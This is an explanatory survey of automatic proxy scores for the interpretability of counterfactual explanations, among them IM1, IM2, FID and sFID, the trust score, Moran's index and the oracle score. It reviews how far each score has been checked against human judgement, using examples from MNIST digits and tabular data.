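# Measuring the interpretability of counterfactual explanations: proxy scores and how far they have been validated

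## Counterfactual explanations and why they are scored automatically

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input that a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) assigns to a different class from the original. It explains the original decision by showing what change would have led to a different one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the idea its standard form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, with a loan as their main example. The system refuses a loan to an applicant earning £30,000, and the explanation shows that it would have approved the loan if she had earned £45,000. She can act on this or dispute it without knowing how the classifier works inside, which in a modern neural network may involve millions of interacting variables.

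Images work the same way. One example is a handwritten 9 from MNIST, a public collection of small grey-scale digits on which researchers test many of these methods. A counterfactual explanation of why a classifier reads this image as a 9 rather than a 4 is a second image, as close to the first as possible, that the classifier reads as a 4. Ideally, it has the same pen strokes with the top of the loop opened. Here 9 is the source class, 4 is the target class, and the classifier whose decision needs explaining is the explained classifier. The counterfactual is valid if the explained classifier assigns it to the target class, whether or not a person would also see a 4. Most of the difficulty in scoring these explanations arises because the classifier and a person may read the same image differently.

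### The search, and the adversarial examples it also finds

Wachter and colleagues find a counterfactual by solving an optimisation problem:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

For the digit, $x$ is the original image as a list of 784 pixel values, $x'$ is the candidate counterfactual, $f(x')$ is the classifier's output for the candidate, and $y'$ is the target output. The first term shrinks as the output approaches the target. The second term, a distance $d$, shrinks as the candidate approaches the original. $\lambda$ sets how much the first term counts relative to the second. The search adjusts the pixels while the classifier's weights, which were set in training, stay fixed. In practice, one solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$, and solves again until the output is close enough to the target. Because the search can settle on a poor local solution,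 Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result.

The counterfactuals depend heavily on the choice of $d$. The researchers' suggested default divides the absolute change in each feature by that feature's typical spread and adds up the results. It tends to leave most features unchanged. They also show that a worse choice can produce impossible counterfactuals. On data about American law students, a network predicted first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race, which the data set codes as 0 or 1. With plain squared Euclidean distance, the search proposed students whose race was 0.3 or −1.0. Once the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1, it proposed a student with a grade average of −1.6. Rescaling the features brought the grades back into a normal range. The objective itself does not rule out such students, because it contains only a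 target and a distance.

Because of the same gap, adversarial examples can also count as counterfactual explanations. An adversarial example is an input changed so that a classifier gets it wrong, although a person would still see the same class. For example, a classifier might confidently read a 9 with faint speckling as a 4. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that researchers had been computing adversarial examples since 2014. They write a single formula for these and counterfactual explanations: minimise $d(x,x')$ subject to $f(x')=y'$, where $y'$ differs from the original class, so the speckled 9 satisfies it as well as a 9 redrawn to look like a 4.

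In *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) note that an adversarial image can lie closer to the input than a proper counterfactual. In *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, Schut, Costabello and colleagues (2021) ran an adversarial attack and their own method on MNIST. The absolute changes, summed over all pixels, averaged 14.4 for the attack and 38.3 for their method, so ranking the two by distance would favour the attack.

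Researchers disagree about what separates counterfactual images from adversarial ones. Wachter and colleagues, who call an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name", proposed two differences. Work on adversarial examples mostly favours distance measures that spread tiny changes over many pixels, and the resulting images seem to fall slightly outside the space of real images, so they do not depict a "possible world". Browne and Swift reject both differences. They note that other researchers had fooled classifiers by changing a single pixel, and that adversarial images still work after being printed and photographed, which makes it odd to call them impossible. They argue instead that the difference is whether the changed features mean something to people, as income does to a loan applicant and the brightness of one pixel does not.

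*Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review of the field, distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations by their aims: an attacker wants a change that people cannot see, while an explainer wants a change in few features. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, replies that aims belong to the user and cannot define the object. His main criterion is error, since an adversarial example must be misclassified and a counterfactual need not be. A classifier that is never wrong would have no adversarial examples, but one could still ask it for a counterfactual to an image of a 3 and get a similar-looking 9. For real classifiers, the two still overlap enough that Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the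 Lens of Adversarial Examples*, could state conditions under which popular methods of the two kinds are equivalent, and bound how far their solutions differ otherwise.

Freiesleben's argument works as a definition. Schut and colleagues distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples by interpretability, which a counterfactual should have and an adversarial example need not. In practice, the two views are much the same for someone who wants to know whether an altered 9 explains anything. On either view, a person has to look at the image and decide whether it is a 4, and the objective has no term for that judgment.

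### Two definitions of an interpretable counterfactual

Computing interpretability requires a definition that does not rely on human judgement. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, define a counterfactual as interpretable if it lies close to the classifier's training data, and above all to the training examples of the target class. They illustrate the importance of the target class with a house that a model values below £500,000. Adding bedrooms and changing nothing else raises the valuation above that threshold. The new house is still fairly ordinary among houses in general, because only one feature changed, but it is unusual among expensive houses because it has the floor area of a cheap one. Similarly, when their search for counterfactual digits penalised distance from the training data regardless of class, it turned a 5 into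 a supposed 3 that still looked more like a 5.

Schut and colleagues say that an interpretable counterfactual should be realistic and unambiguous. A realistic counterfactual shows something likely to occur. Rebuilding a garage as 100 small rooms might raise a house's predicted price, but the owner would learn nothing from it. An unambiguous counterfactual does not sit on the border between classes. They illustrate both properties with three images of a 9 altered towards a 4: one does not resemble a normal 4, one could pass for either digit, and one is plainly a 4. They define realism as $p(x'\mid y')$, the probability of the image among training examples of the target class. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to $p(y'\mid x')\,p(x')$, the probability of the target class given the image times the probability of the image itself. They treat ambiguity separately, as the uncertainty that remains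 in the data where classes overlap. This matters for digits because some people write 9s that look like 4s, so a borderline image can lie near the training data and still leave a viewer unsure what it shows.

Both definitions use a fact about data in place of a fact about viewers. Schut and colleagues explicitly assume that images likely under the training distribution will look familiar to users and therefore realistic, which is a reasonable guess about people. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, found that researchers mostly base such claims on intuition and then support them with circular computations. For example, a method that generates images inside the data distribution counts as plausible because its images are inside the data distribution. They see no guarantee that anyone will find an in-distribution counterfactual plausible.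 Closeness to the original doesn't guarantee plausibility either, since a house with 2.312 rooms is very close to a house with 2 rooms but is not plausible.

The intuitions can also conflict. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, distinguish methods that equate plausibility with closeness to the original, resemblance to the data, or resemblance to a typical member of the target class. Van Looveren and Klaise report that making a counterfactual more interpretable in their sense often means changing more of the input, so a method can do better by one of these standards and worse by another.

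### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. It classifies evaluations by how closely they resemble real use.

In application-grounded evaluation, people who would use the explanations do all or most of the work the explanations are for. For a diagnostic aid, doctors make diagnoses. Freiesleben imagines a postal service that studies counterfactuals to improve its digit reader, and an application-grounded test there would count the faults its engineers found. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people, but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. An experimenter might show participants two explanations and ask which is better, or show them an explanation with an input and ask what the classifier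 will output or what must change for the output to change.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formula, rather than people, to estimate the quality of an explanation. The result is a proxy score. For counterfactual images, the best-known proxy scores include IM1, IM2 and the oracle score. IM1 and IM2 compare how well networks trained on different classes reconstruct the image. The oracle score is the share of counterfactuals on which a second classifier agrees with the classifier being explained. A proxy score for realism is often called computational plausibility.

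Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level most appropriate once someone has validated the proxy, for instance in human-grounded experiments. They allow that it may also suit methods too immature to test on people, and cases where a human experiment would be unethical. Validating the proxy first matters because a formula can be optimised just as easily when it tracks nothing that a person would notice.

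### Why few researchers ask people

Researchers who skip human evaluation usually give a reason. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention time, money and ethics approval. Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, add that experts are hard and expensive to recruit, and that people differ so much in what they find reasonable that a repeated study may not give the same result. Schut and colleagues decided against human evaluation because it can't be automated, so it is hard to do at scale and unsuitable for tuning hyperparameters, the algorithm settings that designers choose by trial. Hvilshøj and colleagues left out human studies because they are "typically domain specific" and so can't serve as a general test.

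Most research groups can afford to pay people to rate their explanations once, but not every time they tune a method. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, paid lay participants £2.75 each for a median of 15 minutes' work. The 167 participants whose answers they analysed gave about 24 sets of ratings for each of 85 explanations. That comes to roughly £460, or £5.40 per explanation, before any platform fees and the researchers' own time. Van Looveren and Klaise generated 1,500 counterfactuals for each of six versions of their search on MNIST alone, and rating all 9,000 at the same rate would cost nearly £49,000. Digits are probably quicker to judge than the tables that Liedeker and colleagues showed, and a sample would be enough, but automatic scoring would still be far cheaper.

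Tuning justifies using a proxy score but not leaving it unvalidated, because a validation study does not have to run inside the tuning loop. One group can validate the score for a given kind of data, and every later paper can rely on that study. If people's judgements of digits do not carry over to faces, as the objection about domains holds, human studies are more necessary, because a score that agrees with people on digits may not agree with them on faces.

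Keane and colleagues surveyed 100 counterfactual methods and report that 21% had been tested with users, although elsewhere in the same paper the figure is 25 of 100. Of all 117 papers they examined, 36 contained some kind of user study, and many of those compared counterfactuals with giving no explanation. Only 7 of the 100 method papers compared one method with another in a user test, although researchers use proxy scores mainly to rank methods.

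Human evaluation seems even rarer in explainable AI research as a whole, but estimates depend on how papers are counted. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched titles and abstracts, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, and could confirm a human evaluation in 128 of them, or 0.7%. They argue that even a tenfold error would only bring the figure to 7%, but the error could be larger because a paper can include a user study without mentioning it in the abstract. An earlier survey they cite, by Nauta and colleagues, found evaluation with users in one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences. One in five is the safer estimate, and it is also about what Keane and colleagues found for counterfactual methods.

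### What would count as evidence for a score

Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is named after. It is unrelated to the validity of a counterfactual. An interpretability score has construct validity to the extent that its values vary with interpretability rather than with something else, such as the thickness of the pen strokes. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that the usual notions of interpretability have face validity, meaning that they look reasonable to people, but regard this as only a first test.

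Reading a score's formula can reveal ways for a bad image to get a good value. The easiest further check is to test the score on cases where nobody disputes the answer. A score for the 9-to-4 problem should rate a real handwritten 4 above both random noise and a 9 with adversarial speckling. Failing this check is strong evidence against a score, but passing it shows little, because telling digits from noise is far easier than ranking two decent counterfactuals.

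A more direct test of a proxy score is whether it rises and falls with people's ratings of the same counterfactuals. Keane and colleagues call for studies of this sort to find out which distance measure best matches what people consider a good explanation, how many changed features people will tolerate, and whether they can spot a counterfactual that lies outside the data distribution. They cite experiments by Förster and colleagues in which people rated explanations with two or three changed features well above those with only one, contrary to the usual assumption that fewer changes are better.

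One weakness of ratings is that people can like an explanation that teaches them nothing. Liedeker and colleagues cite studies in which counterfactuals improved comprehension without raising trust or satisfaction, and others that found the opposite. The most demanding evidence therefore comes from testing what people can do. People who have studied counterfactuals with good scores should be better at predicting the classifier's next decision, or at saying which stroke would turn its 9 into a 4, than people who have studied ones with bad scores. The simplified tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim describe already measure both abilities, and lay participants can do them.

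## Scores that measure resemblance to the training data

Van Looveren and Klaise apply their definition of interpretability with two scores, IM1 and IM2, which use autoencoders to measure how close a counterfactual lies to the training data of the target class. Comparing pixels works badly because two handwritten 4s that differ only in slant may have few bright pixels in common, while a 9 and a 4 by the same hand may share most of theirs.

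An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input, such as an image, into a short code and then rebuilds the input from it. Training minimizes the difference between the rebuilt images and the originals. The code is too short to store every pixel separately, so the network has to rely on regularities in its training images. A network trained only on 4s will usually rebuild a new 4 well, but it may blur a 9 or make it look more like a 4. The size of the error is therefore a rough measure of how much an image differs from the network's training images.

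### IM1 and IM2

On MNIST the two scores require eleven autoencoders, one for each digit and one for all ten digits together. Scoring a 9 that a method has changed into a 4 involves three of them: $AE_t$, which has seen only the target class (4s), $AE_s$, which has seen only the source class (9s), and $AE$, which has seen every digit. IM1 is the ratio of two rebuilding errors:

$$\mathrm{IM1}(x')=\frac{\lVert x'-AE_t(x')\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x'-AE_s(x')\rVert_2^2+\epsilon}$$

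The numerator of IM1 is the squared difference between the counterfactual $x'$ and the 4-network's reconstruction of it, summed over all pixels. The denominator is the same quantity for the 9-network, plus a tiny constant $\epsilon$ to prevent division by zero. If the 4-network's error is 10 and the 9-network's is 20, IM1 is 0.5. If the errors are swapped, it is 2. Van Looveren and Klaise take a lower value to mean that the counterfactual is closer to the target class than to the source class, and therefore more interpretable. However, the 4-network has a smaller error than the 9-network only when IM1 is below 1.

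A ratio does not show how large its two errors are. Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019), in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, report the errors separately for one of their own methods. The target-class error averaged 3.37 and the source-class error 3.32, so the two networks rebuilt the images about equally badly.

IM2 compares two rebuilt images with each other:

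$$\mathrm{IM2}(x')=\frac{\lVert AE_t(x')-AE(x')\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x'\rVert_1+\epsilon}$$

If the counterfactual is a 4, the 4-network and the all-digit network should reconstruct it as nearly the same 4, so the numerator will be small. If it is still a 9 with a few altered pixels, the all-digit network will probably reconstruct a 9 while the 4-network produces something else. Van Looveren and Klaise take a low IM2 to mean that the target class describes the image as well as the whole data set does.

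IM2 is divided by the sum of the absolute pixel values, which is meant to make the score comparable across classes but also makes it harder to interpret. Mahajan and colleagues obtained a much better IM2 than Van Looveren and Klaise had, but could not tell whether their reconstructions agreed more closely or their counterfactuals had larger pixel values. Van Looveren and Klaise's classifier takes pixels between −0.5 and 0.5, so black background and white ink have the same absolute value. If they computed IM2 on the same scale, dividing by this sum would hardly correct for the amount of ink.

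Van Looveren and Klaise illustrate both scores with a handwritten 5. One search produced a supposed 3 that still looked more like a 5. Its IM1 is 1.81, meaning that the network trained on 3s reconstructs the image with 1.81 times the error of the network trained on 5s. Its IM2 is 0.15, and the network trained on all digits reconstructs it as a clear 5. An improved search turned a 5 into a readable 6, with an IM1 of 1.04 and an IM2 of 0.12.

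The readable image does better on both scores. But its IM1 of 1.04 is still above 1, which means the 5-network rebuilds it slightly better than the 6-network does. This is probably because the search starts from a 5 and penalises every change, so much of the 5 remains in the counterfactual. An IM1 of 1 is therefore not a reliable cutoff, and the score is more useful for comparing counterfactuals than for judging one alone.

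Scores are harder to compare when the target classes differ. The scores for the 3 and the 6 use different networks in the numerator, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, warns that reconstruction quality may vary across classes. Some of the gap between 1.81 and 1.04 could come from the 3-network being worse at reconstructing 3s than the 6-network is at reconstructing 6s.

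### The original MNIST experiment

Van Looveren and Klaise used the scores to compare six versions of their search. All six penalise the size of the change. Beyond that, they combine three terms in different ways:

- The prediction term pushes the explained classifier's output away from the source class.
- The autoencoder term penalises the all-digit network's rebuilding error, which keeps the image near the training data in general.
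- The prototype term pulls the image towards a typical member of one particular class.

The method runs the training images through the compressing half of an autoencoder. For each class, it averages the five codes nearest to the original image's code to form a prototype. The search, rather than the user, then chooses the target class by picking the nearest prototype from a class other than the source class. It penalises the squared distance between that prototype and the candidate's code.

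They drew 50 test digits from each of the ten classes and ran every version three times per digit from different random seeds, which gave 1,500 counterfactuals per version. The mean scores were:

| Terms in the search, besides the size of the change | IM1 | IM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1.56 | 0.165 |
| Prediction, autoencoder | 1.36 | 0.160 |
| Prediction, prototype | 1.16 | 0.109 |
| Prediction, autoencoder, prototype | 1.21 | 0.126 |
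| Prototype | 1.10 | 0.110 |
| Autoencoder, prototype | 1.19 | 0.127 |

Prototypes lowered both scores by far more than the 95% confidence bounds, which were at most 0.03 for IM1 and 0.004 for IM2. Even the lowest mean IM1 was above 1. Adding the autoencoder term to a search that already had prototypes made both scores worse, although the term is meant to keep images near the data. Van Looveren and Klaise also halved the weight of the prototype term in those versions, from 200 to 100, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

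The improvement was larger on tabular data. Each row gave 30 measurements of cell nuclei from a breast tumour, and the classifier labelled the tumour benign or malignant. Across 95 counterfactuals per version, adding prototypes cut the mean IM1 from 2.07 to 0.94, and then dropping the prediction term cut it to 0.88. With prototypes, the target-class network did rebuild the counterfactuals better on average than the original-class network.

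These results show that prototypes improve IM1 and IM2, but not that better scores make a counterfactual easier to read. Van Looveren and Klaise asked no human raters, but they offer two kinds of support for that link. One is their own inspection of the images. In one example, the two versions without prototypes barely changed a 2, while the four with prototypes turned it into a clear 0.

Their other support is a statistical test of how well each version's counterfactuals match real digits of the same class, measured by the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of samples. For each target class, the test picks the version with the smallest discrepancy and checks whether the others are significantly worse. Van Looveren and Klaise ran it 100 times per class. In classes with more than 200 counterfactuals from every version, the two versions without prototypes were mostly significantly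 worse.

This result agrees with IM1 and IM2 but gives them only limited support. Only five of the ten digits had more than 200 counterfactuals from every version, and the sample for target class 1 was eight images. More importantly, the test compared features from the last hidden layer of the classifier being explained. Adversarial examples mislead that same network, so its features are a poor substitute for an independent observer.

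Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026) later repeated part of the comparison in *Does Target Class Matter?*. They ran five counterfactual methods on MNIST with six network designs, aiming at every possible target class rather than only the nearest. The prototype search again had a better mean IM1 than a plain search modelled on Wachter and colleagues' method (1.08 against 1.60), but the plain search had the better IM2 (0.111 against 0.253). The set-ups differ in several ways, but the original IM2 result evidently depends on details that the IM1 result does not.

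Researchers still use both scores. *An Explainable Gaussian Process Auto-encoder for Tabular Data* (2025) reports IM1 and IM2 for tabular data, and *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) uses IM1 on MNIST. The computing they require makes them harder to use. DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, notes in its online catalogue of evaluation measures that training an autoencoder for each class takes considerable computing. Eleven small networks are enough for digits, but a dataset with 1,000 classes would need 1,001.

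### Fréchet Inception Distance

Van Looveren and Klaise found that the version of their method with only the prediction term scored well on their statistical test when they pooled all ten digits instead of testing each class separately. Most of its counterfactuals looked almost the same as the originals, so the pooled counterfactuals resembled the pooled digits. They compared these images to adversarial examples and kept the classes separate in the test.

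The same problem affects the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the usual score for the realism of counterfactual photographs. FID compares two sets of images, so it gives no value for a single counterfactual. It passes every image through Inception-v3, a network that others trained to classify photographs, and records the network's internal features. It then summarises each set by the mean $\mu$ of those features and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together. With $r$ for the real images and $c$ for the counterfactuals:

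$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_c\rVert_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_c-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_c)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the two averages. The second term is a trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It grows as the two sets differ more in how their features spread and vary together. A lower FID is better, and two sets with the same means and covariances have an FID of 0.

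Researchers usually use the original inputs as the set of real images. A method that returned every photograph unchanged would therefore score a perfect 0, because the two sets would be identical. Real methods do change the images, but a counterfactual that adds a smile to a face may leave the hair, background and clothes alone. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) argue in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* that these untouched pixels dominate the measurement.

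Their remedy is a split version, sFID. They divide the photographs into two sets at random, make counterfactuals from one set, and compute the FID between those counterfactuals and the photographs in the other, so that no counterfactual is compared with a set containing its own original. They repeat this ten times and take the mean. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) gives the same reason for reporting sFID alongside FID.

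The split can change which method looks better. Jeanneret and colleagues make counterfactuals by attacking a classifier through a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise, and then refining the result. The unrefined edits can contain visible artefacts. When the method changed the apparent age of faces, the unrefined edits had a better FID than the refined ones (3.93 against 4.23) but a worse sFID (6.71 against 6.20).

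Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) found a larger reversal in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, which describes "a strong bias in FID" towards methods that barely alter the image. On photographs of Egyptian and Persian cats, they compared their method with a version of Jeanneret and colleagues' method that keeps changes sparse. The sparse method had a better FID (93.6 against 102.7) but a worse sFID (156.7 against 140.7).

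The split does not entirely remove the advantage of small edits. A method that did nothing would still output real photographs, so its sFID would equal the distance between two random halves of the data, which is about as low as sFID is likely to get. The advantage also appears with real edits in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method that changes only a chosen region of the image. When the method could repaint the whole animal to turn zebras into sorrel horses and back, FID was 32.8 and sFID 41.5. When it could alter only random brush-shaped areas covering 10–20% of the picture, FID fell to 6.7 and sFID to 15.0, although the share of valid counterfactuals dropped from 98.9% to 87.6%.

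Sobieski and colleagues attribute the better scores largely to the parts of the image that the method left unchanged. Sample size may also have contributed, because they had discarded images in which the animal was too large, and both FID and sFID are sensitive to the number of images.

Neither score takes account of class, so a zebra that should have become a horse but is still a zebra counts as realistic. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes two distances. $\mathrm{FID}_t$ compares the counterfactuals with real images of the target class to measure realism, and $\mathrm{FID}_s$ compares them with real images of the source class to measure how close they stay to that class. Counterfactuals that never leave the source class get a low $\mathrm{FID}_s$ and a high $\mathrm{FID}_t$, so reporting both reveals a failure that a single pooled score could hide.

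In one experiment, for example, Sevellec and colleagues retrained CounterFlow, a generative network that moves an image from one class to another, without the two class labels it normally receives. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Validity fell from 100% to 8.6%. $\mathrm{FID}_s$ improved from 117.03 to 83.24 because most images had hardly changed, while $\mathrm{FID}_t$ nearly doubled from 62.54 to 121.72. The researchers warn against reading either distance as a sign of quality when validity is this low.

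Separating the classes brings the measurement closer to Van Looveren and Klaise's definition, which also gives priority to the target class. But a method that ignored its input and returned a random real photograph of the target class would still have an excellent $\mathrm{FID}_t$. $\mathrm{FID}_s$ would not fully reveal this failure, because it compares the counterfactuals with the source class as a whole, not each counterfactual with its own original.

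The two distances also need many images of each class. ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, has only 50 validation images per class, which Sevellec and colleagues consider too few for a reliable estimate. For MNIST, they had to take the features from the classifier being explained instead of Inception-v3, because a network trained on photographs is poorly suited to digits. Using that classifier's features raises the same concern as Van Looveren and Klaise's test.

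### Closeness and trust score for tables of data

A row in a table has far fewer values than an image has pixels, so researchers can measure its distance to the training data directly. Liedeker and colleagues use two such scores. The first, closeness, is the average distance from the counterfactual to its $k$ nearest neighbours in the training data, here with $k=5$:

$$\mathrm{Closeness}(x')=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert x'-x_{(i)}\rVert_1$$

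Here $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th nearest training example, and the distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all features. Despite the name, a lower value is better. The neighbours may belong to any class, so Van Looveren and Klaise's cheap house with extra bedrooms can score well because it is close to other cheap houses.

The trust score does take class into account. Other researchers devised it to judge whether a classifier's prediction deserves trust, and it is also a ratio:

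$$\mathrm{TrustScore}(x')=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{pred}}}$$

$d_{\text{pred}}$ is the average distance to the three nearest training examples of the class that the explained classifier assigns to the counterfactual, which is the target class if the counterfactual is valid. $d_{\text{other}}$ is the same average for whichever other class is nearest. If $d_{\text{pred}}$ is 2 and $d_{\text{other}}$ is 3, the trust score is 1.5, and higher is better. The house with extra bedrooms would probably score below 1, because its nearest neighbours are cheap houses. With only two classes, the trust score is much like the reciprocal of IM1, with distances in place of rebuilding errors.

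Both scores take little computation and are easy to check by hand, since anyone can look up the neighbours. But they depend heavily on how the researcher converts the table into numbers. Liedeker and colleagues rescale each numerical feature to between −1 and 1 and give every category its own column. If those columns hold 0s and 1s, changing a mushroom's odour from fishy to none adds 2 to the distance, because one column drops by 1 and another rises by 1. Moving a patient's age from the lowest in the data to the highest also adds 2. People may not regard those two changes as equally large.

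### Moran's index as a screen for broken images

Kareem and colleagues propose a check that needs no training data and no second network. Moran's index is a statistic from geography that measures whether neighbouring places have similar values. For an image, the places are its $n$ pixels:

$$I=\frac{n}{W}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}w_{ij}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_j-\bar{x})}{\sum_{i}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, $\bar{x}$ is the average brightness, and $W$ is the sum of all the weights $w_{ij}$. Kareem and colleagues set $w_{ij}$ to 1 if pixel $j$ is one of the eight pixels around pixel $i$, and 0 otherwise. Each pair of neighbours adds a positive amount if both are brighter than average or both are darker, and a negative amount if one is brighter and the other darker.

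An image made of large even patches has an index near 1, and random noise has one near 0. The index is lowest, approaching −1, when neighbouring pixels differ systematically. If each pixel is compared with its eight neighbours, a fine checkerboard has an index near 0, because each pixel matches its four diagonal neighbours and differs from the other four. A handwritten digit typically has a much higher index, about 0.7, because its strokes and background form continuous areas.

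Kareem and colleagues give the example of changing a 7 into a 3, and show the results from four of the five methods they compare. The original 7 has an index of 0.723. Three of the counterfactuals, all from methods that use a generative network, have values between 0.685 and 0.728. The fourth, from the prototype search, has a value of 0.451, mainly because of a checkerboard pattern in its bottom right corner. Across all their MNIST counterfactuals, the prototype search averaged 0.50, and the other four methods averaged between 0.68 and 0.70.

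IM1 ranked the prototype search best of the five on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, while IM2 ranked it last on both. IM1 was the only score that failed to detect the problem on both datasets. A fourth measure, which compares the visual structure of counterfactuals with that of training images from the target class, ranked the prototype search clearly last on MNIST but scored it almost the same as the plain search on CIFAR-10. Kareem and colleagues tentatively link the low averages to checkerboard patterns, based on one example.

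Moran's index cannot replace the other scores, because it contains no information about class. The original 7 has a higher index than two of the three successful-looking 3s, and a smooth grey blob could score higher than all of them. Kareem and colleagues also tried the absolute difference between the original's index and the counterfactual's. The plain search did best on this measure on MNIST, probably because its images were so close to the originals. They present the index as a diagnostic that can filter out some implausible images, and they assume without testing that smoother images are easier to interpret.

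Kareem and colleagues also checked whether the plausibility scores rank the images similarly. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores put all the images in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation between IM1 and the measure of visual structure was 0.014 over 22,877 MNIST counterfactuals and −0.066 over 12,353 from CIFAR-10. Moran's index correlated somewhat more strongly with that measure, at 0.262 and 0.17. Scores that correlate this weakly cannot all be good measures of the same quality, and the correlations don't show which of them, if any, matches what people see. They plan a user study to find out.

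## Scores that ask a second classifier

Validity requires neither training data nor autoencoders. It is the share of counterfactuals that the explained classifier assigns to the target class:

$$\mathrm{Validity}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x'_i)=t_i\bigr]$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs for which a method tried to produce a counterfactual, $f(x'_i)$ is the class the explained classifier assigns to the $i$-th result, and $t_i$ is the target class. The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. If the target class is 4 and the classifier classifies 95 of 100 altered 9s as 4s, validity is 95%.

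The measure goes by several names, and the definitions differ slightly. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) calls it target accuracy and separately counts the images that stay in the source class. The remaining images land in a third class. Hvilshøj and colleagues also describe it as the share of images that reach the target class, but their formula counts any change of class, so a 9 meant to become a 4 would count as a success if the classifier labelled it a 7.

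Validity mostly measures whether the search for a counterfactual succeeded, so adversarial examples pass too. Väth and colleagues describe two boundaries between the classes, one where the explained classifier's prediction changes and one where the true class changes. Validity depends only on the first, so a speckled 9 passes if the classifier labels it as another digit, even though it is still a 9.

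### The oracle score

To approximate the second boundary without people, Hvilshøj and colleagues compute how often a second classifier, the oracle, agrees with the explained one:

$$\mathrm{Oracle}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f(c)=o(c)\bigr]$$

$C$ is the set of counterfactuals, and $o(c)$ is the class the oracle assigns to counterfactual $c$. Despite its name, the oracle can be wrong. *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) instead uses "oracle" to mean the classifier being explained.

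The score rests on the assumption that tiny adversarial changes are specific to one model. Speckling that exploits one network's weights should not change another network's prediction, while opening the loop of a 9 should change the prediction of any network that has learned to recognize digits. Hvilshøj and colleagues concede that an attack on the explained classifier might also work on the oracle, and adversarial changes do sometimes transfer between networks. Their oracle has the same architecture as the explained classifier and differs mainly in its random starting weights, so the two could easily share weaknesses.

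The result also depends on which counterfactuals are included. Suppose a method alters 100 images of a 9, the explained classifier labels 95 of them as 4s, and the oracle labels 60 of those 95 as 4s. Both classifiers still label the other five as 9s.

| What counts as a success | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers choose the target class | 95 valid counterfactuals | 63% |
| Both classifiers choose the target class | 100 attempts | 60% |
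| Both classifiers choose the same class, whatever it is | 100 attempts | 65% |

Hvilshøj and colleagues leave out counterfactuals that failed to change the explained classifier's decision, which gives a score of 63%. Applying their formula to all attempts counts the five failures as agreements and raises the score to 65%. Väth and colleagues therefore consider the oracle score unfit for purpose. They prefer oracle target accuracy, the share of all attempts that the oracle assigns to the target class, which is 60% here.

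Oracle target accuracy also has a weakness, because it ignores the explained classifier's decision. Väth and colleagues ran their method on an untrained network with random weights. None of the counterfactuals changed this network's decision to the target class, yet the five trained oracles assigned between 14% and 23% of them to that class. The method also used a second, well-trained classifier to guide its changes, and that classifier supplied the meaningful content. The images therefore looked somewhat like the target class but explained nothing about the random network. Reporting validity together with the 63% figure avoids both problems, since multiplying the two gives the 60% of counterfactuals that both the explained classifier and the oracle assigned to the target class.

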